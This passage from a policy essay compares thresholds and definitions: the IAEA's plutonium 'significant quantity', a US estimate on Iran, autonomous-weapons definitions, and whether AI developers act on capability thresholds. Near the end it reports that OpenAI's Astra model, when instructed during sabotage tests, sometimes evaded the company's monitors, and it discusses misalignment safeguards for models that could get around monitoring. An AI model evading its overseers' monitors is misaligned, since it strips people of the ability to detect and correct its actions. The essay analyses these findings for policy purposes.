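| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 25 kg | 5 kg | 3 kg |

They used an imaginary fuel plant to show the effect of the choice of figure. Each year about 15 kg of plutonium stays behind in the plant's pipes and machinery, and instruments can estimate this residue only to within 10%. The possible error is 1.5 kg after one year and 7.5 kg after five. With a significant quantity of 8 kg, the agency becomes seriously concerned only after about five years. With a figure of 1 kg, it would have to ask the plant to shut down and clean out its equipment in the first year. During the four years between those points, somebody could remove enough plutonium for six small bombs and hide the loss within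 the measurement error.

The agency barely disputed the physics. After the two researchers published a first version in August 1994, agency spokesman David Kyd told the Wall Street Journal that the agency had known for some time that the figures were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. The agency then had about 200 inspectors for some 1,000 facilities, and Kyd estimated that a lower threshold could easily double its annual inspection spending of $68 million.

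Bruno Pellaud, the agency's head of safeguards, replied formally in a letter that Cochran and Paine reprint. He wrote that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the figures, weighing the cost of inspections and the availability of weapons technology as well as the mass of material, and had never found enough reason to change them. He added that inspectors provide a continuum of assurance, because they have some chance of detecting the theft of any amount. On this view, the 8 kg figure determines how hard inspectors look, and a state that takes 7 kg could still be discovered.

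Pellaud's defence is reasonable for a planning figure, but it doesn't fit the agency's definition, which refers to an amount for which a bomb "cannot be excluded". After Nagasaki, nobody could exclude a bomb made from 6 kg. If cost helped to set the number, the agency should have said so in the definition. Officials and journalists took the figure to be the amount of plutonium a bomb needs. For example, Cochran and Paine thought the CIA had used the old rule of thumb when it estimated that North Korea's 8 or 9 kg of plutonium was enough for one or two weapons. They estimated that it could have been enough for five or more.

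The physicist Richard Garwin wanted the plutonium figure lowered to 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had run weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, doubted that terrorists could build a bomb with so little and called the lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". A nuclear fuel company suspected the real aim was to make plutonium recycling too expensive to continue, and pointed out that nobody had ever diverted material from a site under inspection.

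Measurement was another obstacle. Cochran later calculated that a small reprocessing plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year would separate about 800 kg of plutonium and be unable to account for 0.5% to 1% of it. That is 4 to 8 kg, or up to one significant quantity. If the agency had adopted the 1 kg figure, the plant's unaccounted-for plutonium would have exceeded it several times over every year, even with no theft. Cochran saw this as a reason to distrust such plants, though inspectors might see it as a reason to keep a target they can meet with their instruments.

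The figures haven't changed since. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that halving the plutonium figure would require the IAEA, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often. He thinks it is a mistake to call the significant quantity the minimum needed for a bomb, but accepts that the system arguably has a gap if a state can divert enough material for a weapon without being caught.

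After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been working towards a bomb at sites it had never declared, while the IAEA had concentrated on measuring material at the sites it knew about. This gap was a bigger problem than the size of the significant quantity, and lowering that quantity would not have uncovered the sites. The IAEA responded by assessing each country as a whole. Its analysts now map the plausible routes by which a state could acquire material for a weapon, and they adjust inspections to that state's technical abilities and record of cooperation. They still use the 8 kg figure in this looser assessment, because each route ends when the state has one significant quantity.

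Katalina, the lawyer who wants AI law to forbid measurable precursors, cited 8 kg of plutonium as an example of a threshold that works. It works as a target for inspectors, but the IAEA states that its glossary has "no legal status" and isn't meant to settle disputes over definitions. The comparison also depends on plutonium being a physical substance. Inspectors can weigh it, a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the accounts, and 8 kg of it will be as dangerous in thirty years as it is now. A thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, and the model's abilities can grow when somebody finds a better way to use it.

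### A footnote about Iran

American intelligence agencies similarly had to decide which of Iran's activities counted as a nuclear weapons programme. Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* describes the point when a country comes close to a bomb as an especially acute challenge because it is so ambiguous. Intelligence officers first have to establish the status of each piece a weapon requires. The main ones are enough enriched uranium or plutonium, a working design and a means of delivery, and a country can stop work on one while continuing with another.

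In November 2007 US intelligence agencies completed a joint estimate, *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, and the government published its main findings on 3 December. In the first finding, the agencies judged with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, together with covert work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded Iran's "declared civil work related to uranium conversion and enrichment".

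The excluded work mattered because Iran was running centrifuges at Natanz, under IAEA inspection, that could enrich uranium for a reactor or, if they ran for longer, for a bomb. Elsewhere in the findings, the agencies judged that Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015, and that it was at least keeping open the option to build one. All of this was in a few pages, but most people learned of the estimate through headlines about a halted programme.

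President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad of Iran declared a victory. George W. Bush later wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had limited his military options, because he couldn't explain attacking the nuclear facilities of a country whose weapons programme his own agencies had found inactive. The estimate did not stop diplomacy altogether, and the Security Council imposed further sanctions in March 2008. Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told senators that February that with more time he would have described the programme differently, making it plain that only one part had stopped, and perhaps the least significant part.

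The analysts had a good reason for their definition. If they had counted every centrifuge as part of a weapons programme, they would have had to report that the programme was continuing, which would have obscured their most important new discovery. Later evidence broadly supported them. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found no credible sign of any after 2009.

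The agencies' narrow definition separated declared work from covert work, but Iran and its critics disagreed about when a government has to declare a facility. In September 2009, Western leaders revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. Covert enrichment work counted under the footnote, so a critic could argue that the programme had resumed by the estimate's own terms. Iran replied that the plant wasn't covert, because under the older inspection rules it had to report a new facility only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

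The footnote was an analytical definition, written to make one finding clear, and it had no legal effect. Readers still treated it as a verdict, and it changed what a president thought he could do. The agencies could have avoided much of the trouble if their first sentence had reported the two activities separately, saying that Iran had stopped designing a weapon but was still learning to make the material for one.

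## The dispute over whether to define autonomous weapons

The analysts couldn't control how readers used the definition in the Iran footnote. The British government has a similar worry about defining autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike. It has declined to adopt an official definition, partly because it expects campaigners to use any definition as the basis for a ban. Practically no weapon could meet its previous definition.

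### A bar that no weapon reached

The Ministry of Defence used to require an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and called simpler machines "automated". Some drones circle over a battlefield until they detect an enemy radar, then dive into it without anyone approving the attack on that particular radar. Under this definition, they counted only as automated because they don't understand why their commander wants radars destroyed.

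The campaign group Article 36 objected that the ministry had defined autonomous weapons in a way that made them technically infeasible for the foreseeable future. Its paper *Shifting definitions* (2018) explains that ministers could then announce that Britain had no plans to develop any, which sounded progressive but didn't stop the armed forces from building increasingly autonomous weapons. In Kasirzadeh's terms, the definition was reliable but not valid, because assessors could easily agree that the radar-hunting drone fell outside it but could not infer from this how dangerous the drone was.

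AI systems may eventually be able to do what the ministry described. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity includes a similar capability, in which a model can plan and carry out an attack from "a high level desired goal".

In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI asked the government to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons the same as, or similar to, the one used by the rest of the world. Army Technology reported the committee's warning that Britain could otherwise find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". Ministers rejected the change, but a ministry paper published soon afterwards conceded that people use the word "autonomous" differently. An engineer might apply it even to a simple mechanical device, while a lawyer might reserve it for something with agency. The paper found the word more useful for describing how far a machine can carry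 out a particular task by itself.

Article 36 welcomed this as a subtle shift. It wanted a treaty, but it advised Britain to spell out what human control an attack requires before adopting a new definition.

### Four reasons not to rush

In 2023 the ministry had no working definition of autonomous weapons, but ministers made promises that depended on one. That June the defence minister James Cartlidge told the House of Commons that Britain did not possess "fully autonomous weapon systems" and had no intention of developing them, according to Anews' *UK minister* (2023). Members of Parliament couldn't check this claim without knowing what he meant by "fully autonomous". In the same answer he said that weapons which "identify, select and attack targets" must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This is close to a definition, since it describes a class of weapons by what they do and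 sets a requirement for them.

A second Lords committee was studying AI in weapons that year. At its first public hearing, recorded in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the chair asked how the witnesses would define autonomous weapons. Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, wasn't convinced that anyone should, at least for the purposes of the debate. He gave four reasons:

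- Most definitions would cover weapons that armed forces have used for decades, such as radar-homing missiles from the 1980s.
- Definitions emphasise autonomy, while the concern is mostly about AI. A landmine arguably acts by itself without any intelligence, and an AI system under human supervision can raise all the same problems as an autonomous one.
- Autonomy is a property of one function, so a weapon can have autonomous functions without being autonomous as a whole.
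- The technology changes so quickly that new systems would soon fall outside a fixed definition.

Lubell preferred principles and rules that apply to every system, whatever people call it. Another witness, Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London, explained that a narrow definition could miss cases where AI selects a target from intelligence data and an ordinary, non-autonomous fighter jet then attacks it.

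A law about weapons that attack without human intervention might not cover a strike in which people oversee an algorithm that picks the target. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) describes a possible example, an American strike on a school during the Iran war. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it didn't catch the error.

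Lubell's first reason is weaker, because a definition can include old weapons without banning them. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told the committee that the ICRC's definition deliberately does this. It covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, which includes mines and the air-defence systems on warships. The ICRC defines the weapons it wants to ban more narrowly, as those with unpredictable effects and those that target people. A warship's defences would stay legal, subject to limits on where, for how long and against what the crew may use them.

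The ICRC's wording also partly addresses the concern about fast-changing technology. It describes what a weapon does and doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a mine laid in 1943 and to a future drone.

Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked where legislators could start if not with a definition. He pointed out that the Pentagon, NATO, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC all had definitions, so the committee could hardly ignore them. Lubell replied that these definitions differed too much to provide a common starting point. He said the United States had at times claimed to use certain systems only under human supervision while Britain had claimed not to have them, when both were talking about the same systems. This example supports Browne at least as well as Lubell, since a shared definition would have exposed the confusion. Lubell also accepted that a treaty on a particular class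 of weapons would have to define it.

The committee sided with Browne. It concluded that Britain could not easily make meaningful policy on autonomous weapons, or take a full part in international talks, without a working definition. The ministry had told it in writing that an overly narrow definition "could become quickly outdated" and hinder those talks. In UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the committee said it thought a "future-proofed" definition was possible and proposed two. A "fully" autonomous weapon could, once switched on, find targets, choose between them and use lethal force without further input from its operator. A "partially" autonomous weapon made some of its own decisions in critical functions, such as identifying or attacking a target.

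The first definition is clear enough to use. The second might cover a tank gunsight that highlights enemy vehicles for the gunner, so it would work better in debate than as the basis for a prohibition.

### Why the government refused

The UK government rejected both definitions in February 2024. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) gives several legal and strategic reasons.

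The government argued on legal grounds that the laws of war already forbid the irresponsible conduct that worried the committee, whatever the weapon is called. It also denied that a definition could by itself determine whether a weapon was lawful or justify a presumption in favour of a ban.

Its strategic argument was that there was a "strong tendency" in the debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It accepted that definitions help policymaking and didn't accuse the committee of wanting such a treaty, but it called the prospect a threat to British defence interests "at the worst possible time", because of Russia's war in Ukraine. It expected adversaries to promote legal limits on other countries' research while developing unsafe weapons themselves, and wanted Britain to remain free to build defences against them.

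The government's remaining objection was that the proposed definitions described a system's potential at one stage of its life, "regardless of the controls" that might apply at other stages. A ban based on them could include a weapon whose controls prevented it from ever acting autonomously. The government called this an unacceptable constraint. It preferred to assess human control across a system's whole life, from design to use.

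Suppose an army buys a drone that can find and attack tanks by itself, and installs a software lock so that it fires only after an operator presses a button. The government would consider it unfair to treat this drone like one without a lock. But the army might be able to remove the lock with an update, and it would have a strong reason to do so once the enemy jammed the operator's signal. AI-guided drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). An outsider who wants to know what the drone might do in a war therefore has good reason to consider what it could do without the lock.

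The same question comes up with AI models that have dangerous abilities behind safeguards. President Biden's executive order included such models in its definition, but the main consequence was a duty to report. A government can more easily accept a definition based on potential when it leads to a reporting duty rather than a ban.

The main weakness in the British refusal to define autonomous weapons is that the government's reasons are mostly objections to a ban, whereas the committee had asked for a working definition. A definition can serve other purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, for example, identify factories for inspection without making their products illegal. The government would reply that campaigners would go on to seek a ban. That may be right, but the American experience suggests that a government can define these weapons and still resist a treaty.

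Peers remained split when they debated the report that April. Computer Weekly reports that some wanted much more caution, while others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

### An American definition without a ban

The US Department of Defense set out its definition in 2012 in Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The weapon counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

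The radar-hunting drone would probably be autonomous under this definition because it decides which radar to attack, whether or not it understands anything. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a second AI system that approved the drone's attacks would not count as an operator. The legal scholar Sari (2026) also concludes that a human must make the assessment reserved to the operator.

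A weapon that meets the American definition isn't illegal, but senior officials generally have to approve it before formal development and again before the armed forces use it. They consider, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks, and it doesn't apply to mines. These exemptions address much of Lubell's worry about older weapons.

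The directive combines a fairly clear definition for selecting cases with a broad standard for judging them, much as Arnold and Bernardo recommend for AI models. It also shares a weakness with AI companies' safety frameworks. The department wrote the directive for itself, its own officials decide what is "appropriate", and its deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

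The definition hasn't led the United States to support a treaty ban. In 2021 the United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, and it was still opposing binding international rules in November 2026. Britain's fear that a national definition would weaken its position in the treaty talks therefore seems exaggerated, though the United States can resist diplomatic pressure more easily than Britain.

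### Describing the weapons in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. At the 2021 review conference, a majority wanted to negotiate binding rules, but the conference agreed only to ten more days of talks on "possible measures". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) blames mainly Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing negotiations.

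In 2023 the members gave a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) three years to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The delegates could therefore set out what an agreement might contain without deciding whether it would be binding.

The *Rolling Text*, a December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon would still count if a person had set the parameters for its targets, or if it could be used without killing anyone.

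Under this draft, a system has to do all three things, which excludes Murray's targeting software because it leaves the attack to a jet. The ICRC's version requires only selecting a target and applying force. Varella (2025) records in *Make It or Break It* that delegates spent a day that September on new ICRC wording for these "critical functions". The ICRC later called the description in the July 2026 draft "workable and principled" and urged governments not to weaken or narrow it (ICRC, 2026).

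The final week began on 31 August 2026, and delegates were still arguing over individual words with a day and a half left. A transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the changes that the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made that Thursday. He deleted one paragraph because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He also replaced words such as "substantially", which he found unhelpfully ambiguous, with "material" throughout, although Jackson and colleagues had listed "material" among the malleable words in AI companies' cyber thresholds.

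On the Friday evening, before the group adopted its report, he put on record how the group understood the description. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows. The designer's intent and the weapon's main function don't matter, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on either.

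He also explained "specific group of targets", a phrase that limits what the description covers. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have determined the group themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If a commander sends a weapon against one chosen column of tanks, the weapon seems to fall outside the description. If the commander orders it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, it falls inside, because the weapon selects which tanks to hit. A dispute could arise if a formation scatters among other vehicles after the weapon is launched.

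The group adopted the report by consensus that night. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the description of the weapons and the statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But it also lists what Russia, the United States and others weakened. The final text no longer mentioned the weapons' design and development, or whether people could predict and explain their behaviour. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots thought the definition itself appeared weaker, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

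Agreement was easier because the text had no legal consequences. Portugal's delegate said the group had more flexibility because it wasn't negotiating a treaty, and France's delegate made a similar point. Turkey joined on the understanding that the description was "without prejudice to future understandings" and created no new obligations. The delegates had agreed on an analytical definition, and nobody knows yet whether they would accept the same words in a treaty that banned some of the weapons.

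Britain also joined the consensus, and its delegate "warmly" welcomed the report a week later, as a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows. The description depends on what a weapon can do, the feature the British government had objected to in 2024. Britain's position changed less than it seems to have, because meeting the description has no automatic consequences for a weapon. Still, Britain would evidently accept a definition based on potential once it came without a ban.

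### "Develop" instead of "negotiate"

The review conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

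Some delegations at the UN talks objected to the word "negotiate" in the expert group's new mandate, so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, but the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

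In 2024, the British government predicted that definitions of autonomous weapons would become starting points for new legal instruments. The description agreed in international talks has become such a starting point. Britain's refusal to define the weapons meant that it didn't supply the first draft, but the talks continued and others wrote one. The agreed description hasn't yet led to a ban, since any member of the talks can still block one.

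Meanwhile, in mid-2026, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, Semafor reports. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told a drone conference in Riga that Britain needed the ability to remove human intervention in some circumstances. He mentioned British missiles that can already fly towards a target, identify it and attack with little human involvement at certain stages, according to Info7's *Evalúa Reino Unido usar armas sin intervención humana*. The government had recently told a UN body that it had no autonomous weapons operating outside human supervision, which could be consistent with Carns's description of the missiles, depending on what counts as supervision.

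The government has also changed its position on new international law, having previously regarded the existing laws of war as sufficient. In December 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that Britain had joined the consensus on preparing an instrument, and the work includes considering a binding protocol, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. Pollard repeated that people must be involved when British forces use weapons that detect, select and engage targets. This describes the weapons by function, much like the Lords committee's definition of "fully" autonomous weapons, which the government rejected.

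## Do precisely worded thresholds bind the developers who write them?

Diplomats in Geneva could agree on what an autonomous weapon is partly because meeting the definition has no automatic consequences. AI developers do attach consequences to their capability thresholds, and since 2025 their models have begun to reach those thresholds. We can now test the main claim made for legal-style definitions, that a company will act on a clearly worded commitment even when it would rather not.

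Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough for outsiders to compare the companies' findings with what they did next. But most of the evidence comes from the companies' own announcements, and nobody outside a company can see what it would have done without the threshold.

| Date | Model and threshold | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, weapons threshold | Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out | Anthropic released the model with its stronger ASL-3 protections |
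| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, High in biology | OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence | OpenAI switched on its biological safeguards at launch |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, High in cyber | OpenAI again treated the model as High as a precaution | OpenAI added cyber safeguards, and critics said it had skipped some |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, Critical in cyber | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | OpenAI paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security controls |
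| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra, Critical in cyber | "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" | OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, with limits on its cyber abilities |

In the first four cases the company acted without concluding that the model had met the threshold.

Anthropic's case is fairly convincing evidence that a threshold can change a decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections and, on the same day, released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, without them, because it could still rule out that Sonnet 4 had reached the threshold. If Anthropic had wanted the protections regardless of the threshold, it would probably have applied them to both models.

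OpenAI's thresholds seem to have affected when it added safeguards more than whether it added them. It outlined its biological safeguards in June 2025, a month before it needed them. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* describes planning in late 2025 "as though each new model" could reach the High threshold. Its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice hacking exercises, rose from 27% in August to 76% in November.

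### Acting without proof

Tests are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it can't, because somebody may later give the model better tools. This hardly mattered with early models, which failed even the easy tests. A model that gets textbook questions about viruses wrong won't guide a novice through laboratory work, so developers could quickly rule out that it had reached the threshold. Once models passed those tests, developers entered what Anthropic described as a "zone of ambiguity", where quick tests are largely inconclusive and laboratory trials take too long.

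A developer in this position has to choose which way to err. Suppose, with invented figures, that extra safeguards cost $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model really is over the threshold. If *p* is the chance that it is, the safeguards are worth their cost when

*p* × $1 billion > $20 million,

which is true whenever *p* is above 2%. Waiting for proof would be a bad bargain.

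If the consequence were a halt in development that cost $500 million, the same calculation would require *p* to exceed 50%. The harm from a model at OpenAI's Critical level should also be larger, which lowers the required *p*. But the company would pay for the halt and the public would suffer most of the harm, so a company that counts only its own losses will want much stronger evidence before it stops.

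Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI's 2025 framework is less definite about uncertain cases. OpenAI lists options for its Safety Advisory Group, which can find that a model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include "cannot rule out". OpenAI comes closest elsewhere in the framework, where it promises to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. It seems to have reached Anthropic's approach mostly through practice.

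An assessment against the definition can therefore have three results: the model meets it, the company cannot rule that out, or the model does not meet it. Companies have mostly reported the second. Safeguards begin when a developer can no longer rule the threshold out, which may happen well below the ability that the definition describes. A developer with poor tests will reach that point sooner than one with good tests, even if their models are identical. Neither framework sets a numerical confidence level for ruling a threshold out. One assessor might accept 80% confidence and another might require 99%, so they could reach opposite findings from the same results even if they agreed on every word of the definition.

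When a company reports that it can't rule out a dangerous ability, an outsider can't easily refute the finding, because it describes the company's own uncertainty. A sceptic might even suspect advertising, since the finding also makes the product sound impressive.

More precise thresholds would probably not have changed the first four findings, because the companies lacked evidence. The case for precision is stronger for the standard of proof, meaning who has to show what and how confidently. A regulator could set this standard in advance without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

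### "In conjunction with"

The February 2026 finding led to an argument about what OpenAI was obliged to do once it had decided to treat a model as High, and that argument depended on how a table was laid out.

The table in OpenAI's framework lists the risk and the safeguards for each threshold in separate columns. For High capability in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. These protections are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's wishes while employees are using it. The risk column describes models that could get around OpenAI's own monitoring, but it introduces them with the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to mount a serious cyberattack, without human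 direction.

Critics claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were required only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model hadn't demonstrated (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

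The critics have the better reading of the text. The phrase appears in the explanation of the danger but not in the list of duties, so it doesn't limit when those duties apply.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument based on the safeguards' purpose. If they exist to contain models that can act alone for long periods, they add little for a model that can't. The ambiguity was also real, and a critic had noticed it long before it became useful to OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, which is generally harsh about the company, suggests in a footnote that the misalignment safeguards may apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and adds that "it's not clear".

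On a third possible reading of the framework, OpenAI did owe misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, but could have met the requirement by showing that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by tests showing that the model can't act by itself, among the claims that can show a model is safe from misalignment.

The third reading differs from OpenAI's when it is unclear whether the model is autonomous. OpenAI's reading required no safeguards until someone demonstrated autonomy, while the third required them until the company had demonstrated that the model lacked it. OpenAI took the more cautious approach to the model's cyber ability, adding protections because it had no proof either way. In the same release, it seems to have resolved doubt in favour of caution for the cyber half of the requirement but not for the autonomy half.

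The wording didn't change OpenAI's decision, since the company kept to its own interpretation. But it gave critics a specific sentence to point to and reporters a specific question to ask, which they wouldn't have had if the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards". Critics reopened the dispute after the Hugging Face incident in July, arguing that models able to work alone for days plainly had long-range autonomy. Those models were newer, however, so the incident couldn't show whether OpenAI had been right about GPT-5.3-Codex.

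### What "halt" meant for Astra

In July some of the same critics argued that an OpenAI model had reached Critical, the level at which the framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this. But he conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute, because it might require flaws that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. Nolan put the question to OpenAI, which didn't answer it.

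Two weeks later OpenAI itself brought up the same threshold, about a different model, Astra. After several days of internal tests and some expert assessments, it concluded on the evening of 6 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability, and it announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes what followed as a slowdown that the framework required.

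The framework's word is "halt", and OpenAI didn't halt everything. OpenAI reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, but that some Astra training and testing met the new security requirements. There are two ways to square this with the text:

- OpenAI had only failed to rule out the threshold, and the framework attaches the halt to reaching it. For models "forecasted to reach" Critical, it requires additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI was adding.
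- The halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. It doesn't have to publish them or finish installing them. A company that kept a completed standard in a drawer would never have to stop at all.

The second reading is less cynical than it sounds, since it rewards a company for preparing early. But OpenAI's framework gives examples of safeguards only for the High level and included no standard for Critical, so outsiders had nothing to compare the new measures with.

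OpenAI's announcements also make it easy to overstate the threshold's effect. OpenAI dates its two-week pause in some training to the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, although the pause resembles the required halt. It attributes narrower changes to the Astra finding. It began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools, such as running code, after previously requiring this only for certain training and tests. It also applied its strictest isolation rules to Astra work. The expanded monitoring was expensive, since monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity it covers, and is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's record that a threshold changed what the company did. Even so, OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny that month and might have done the same without a framework.

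On 1 September, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never declared a model Critical without also declaring it safe to proceed at the same time, so the clause that looked most binding in the framework never clearly applied.

The definition requires "many" critical systems, and the evidence for the finding doesn't clearly meet that requirement. When experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, the model turned previously unknown flaws in both into working attacks. In a separate test, it used two unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A strict reader could say that a browser and an operating system aren't many. OpenAI read the word broadly and accepted a more alarming label than it had to,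 which does it some credit, but it could also have refused the label under the same definition.

OpenAI had just as much discretion in judging whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the framework gives examples of safeguards without setting a passing score. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, as OpenAI says, but nobody outside the company could have said beforehand whether 91.5% would be enough.

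OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relied on this kind of monitoring as a second layer of protection. The company disclosed the weakness, decided the safeguards were sufficient anyway, and released the model.

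The finding did affect what customers got, since at first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out, and OpenAI acknowledged, that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding weaknesses in their own systems. The company was willing to frustrate some paying users because of a capability level, which is roughly how a threshold is supposed to work.

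### The rewrite

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August, when its model Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it used the old version to declare Astra Critical and approve its release.

OpenAI's decision to rewrite its safety rules is easy to defend. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* explains that models were approaching or reaching levels OpenAI had only imagined when it first wrote the document in 2023. OpenAI also wanted the rules to cover all of training, whereas the old framework focused on the period before release. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the revision.

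OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework by early December, but its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, sets out parts of its thinking. The paper argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI eventually aims to produce a safety case, a complete argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, like those nuclear operators prepare. It was working on a framework to "codify these practices", and expected the practices to change.

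OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before public release. The company cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, but doesn't mention a capability threshold as the reason.

These documents rely less on capability thresholds. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards only once a model reached a stated level of ability. The new approach would require a safety argument for any frontier training run, whatever the model can do. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite went in a similar direction. The change removes the awkward question of whether a model has crossed a threshold, but someone still has to judge whether the safety argument is good enough, and a company has more room to be vague in a long argument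 than in a one-sentence threshold.

### Who decides what the words mean

OpenAI interpreted its own framework in each of its cases. Its chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final release decisions, and leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. Leadership can act without the group, which according to OpenAI "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This is a real check, since the board oversees the executives, but the framework gives no outsider a similar power.

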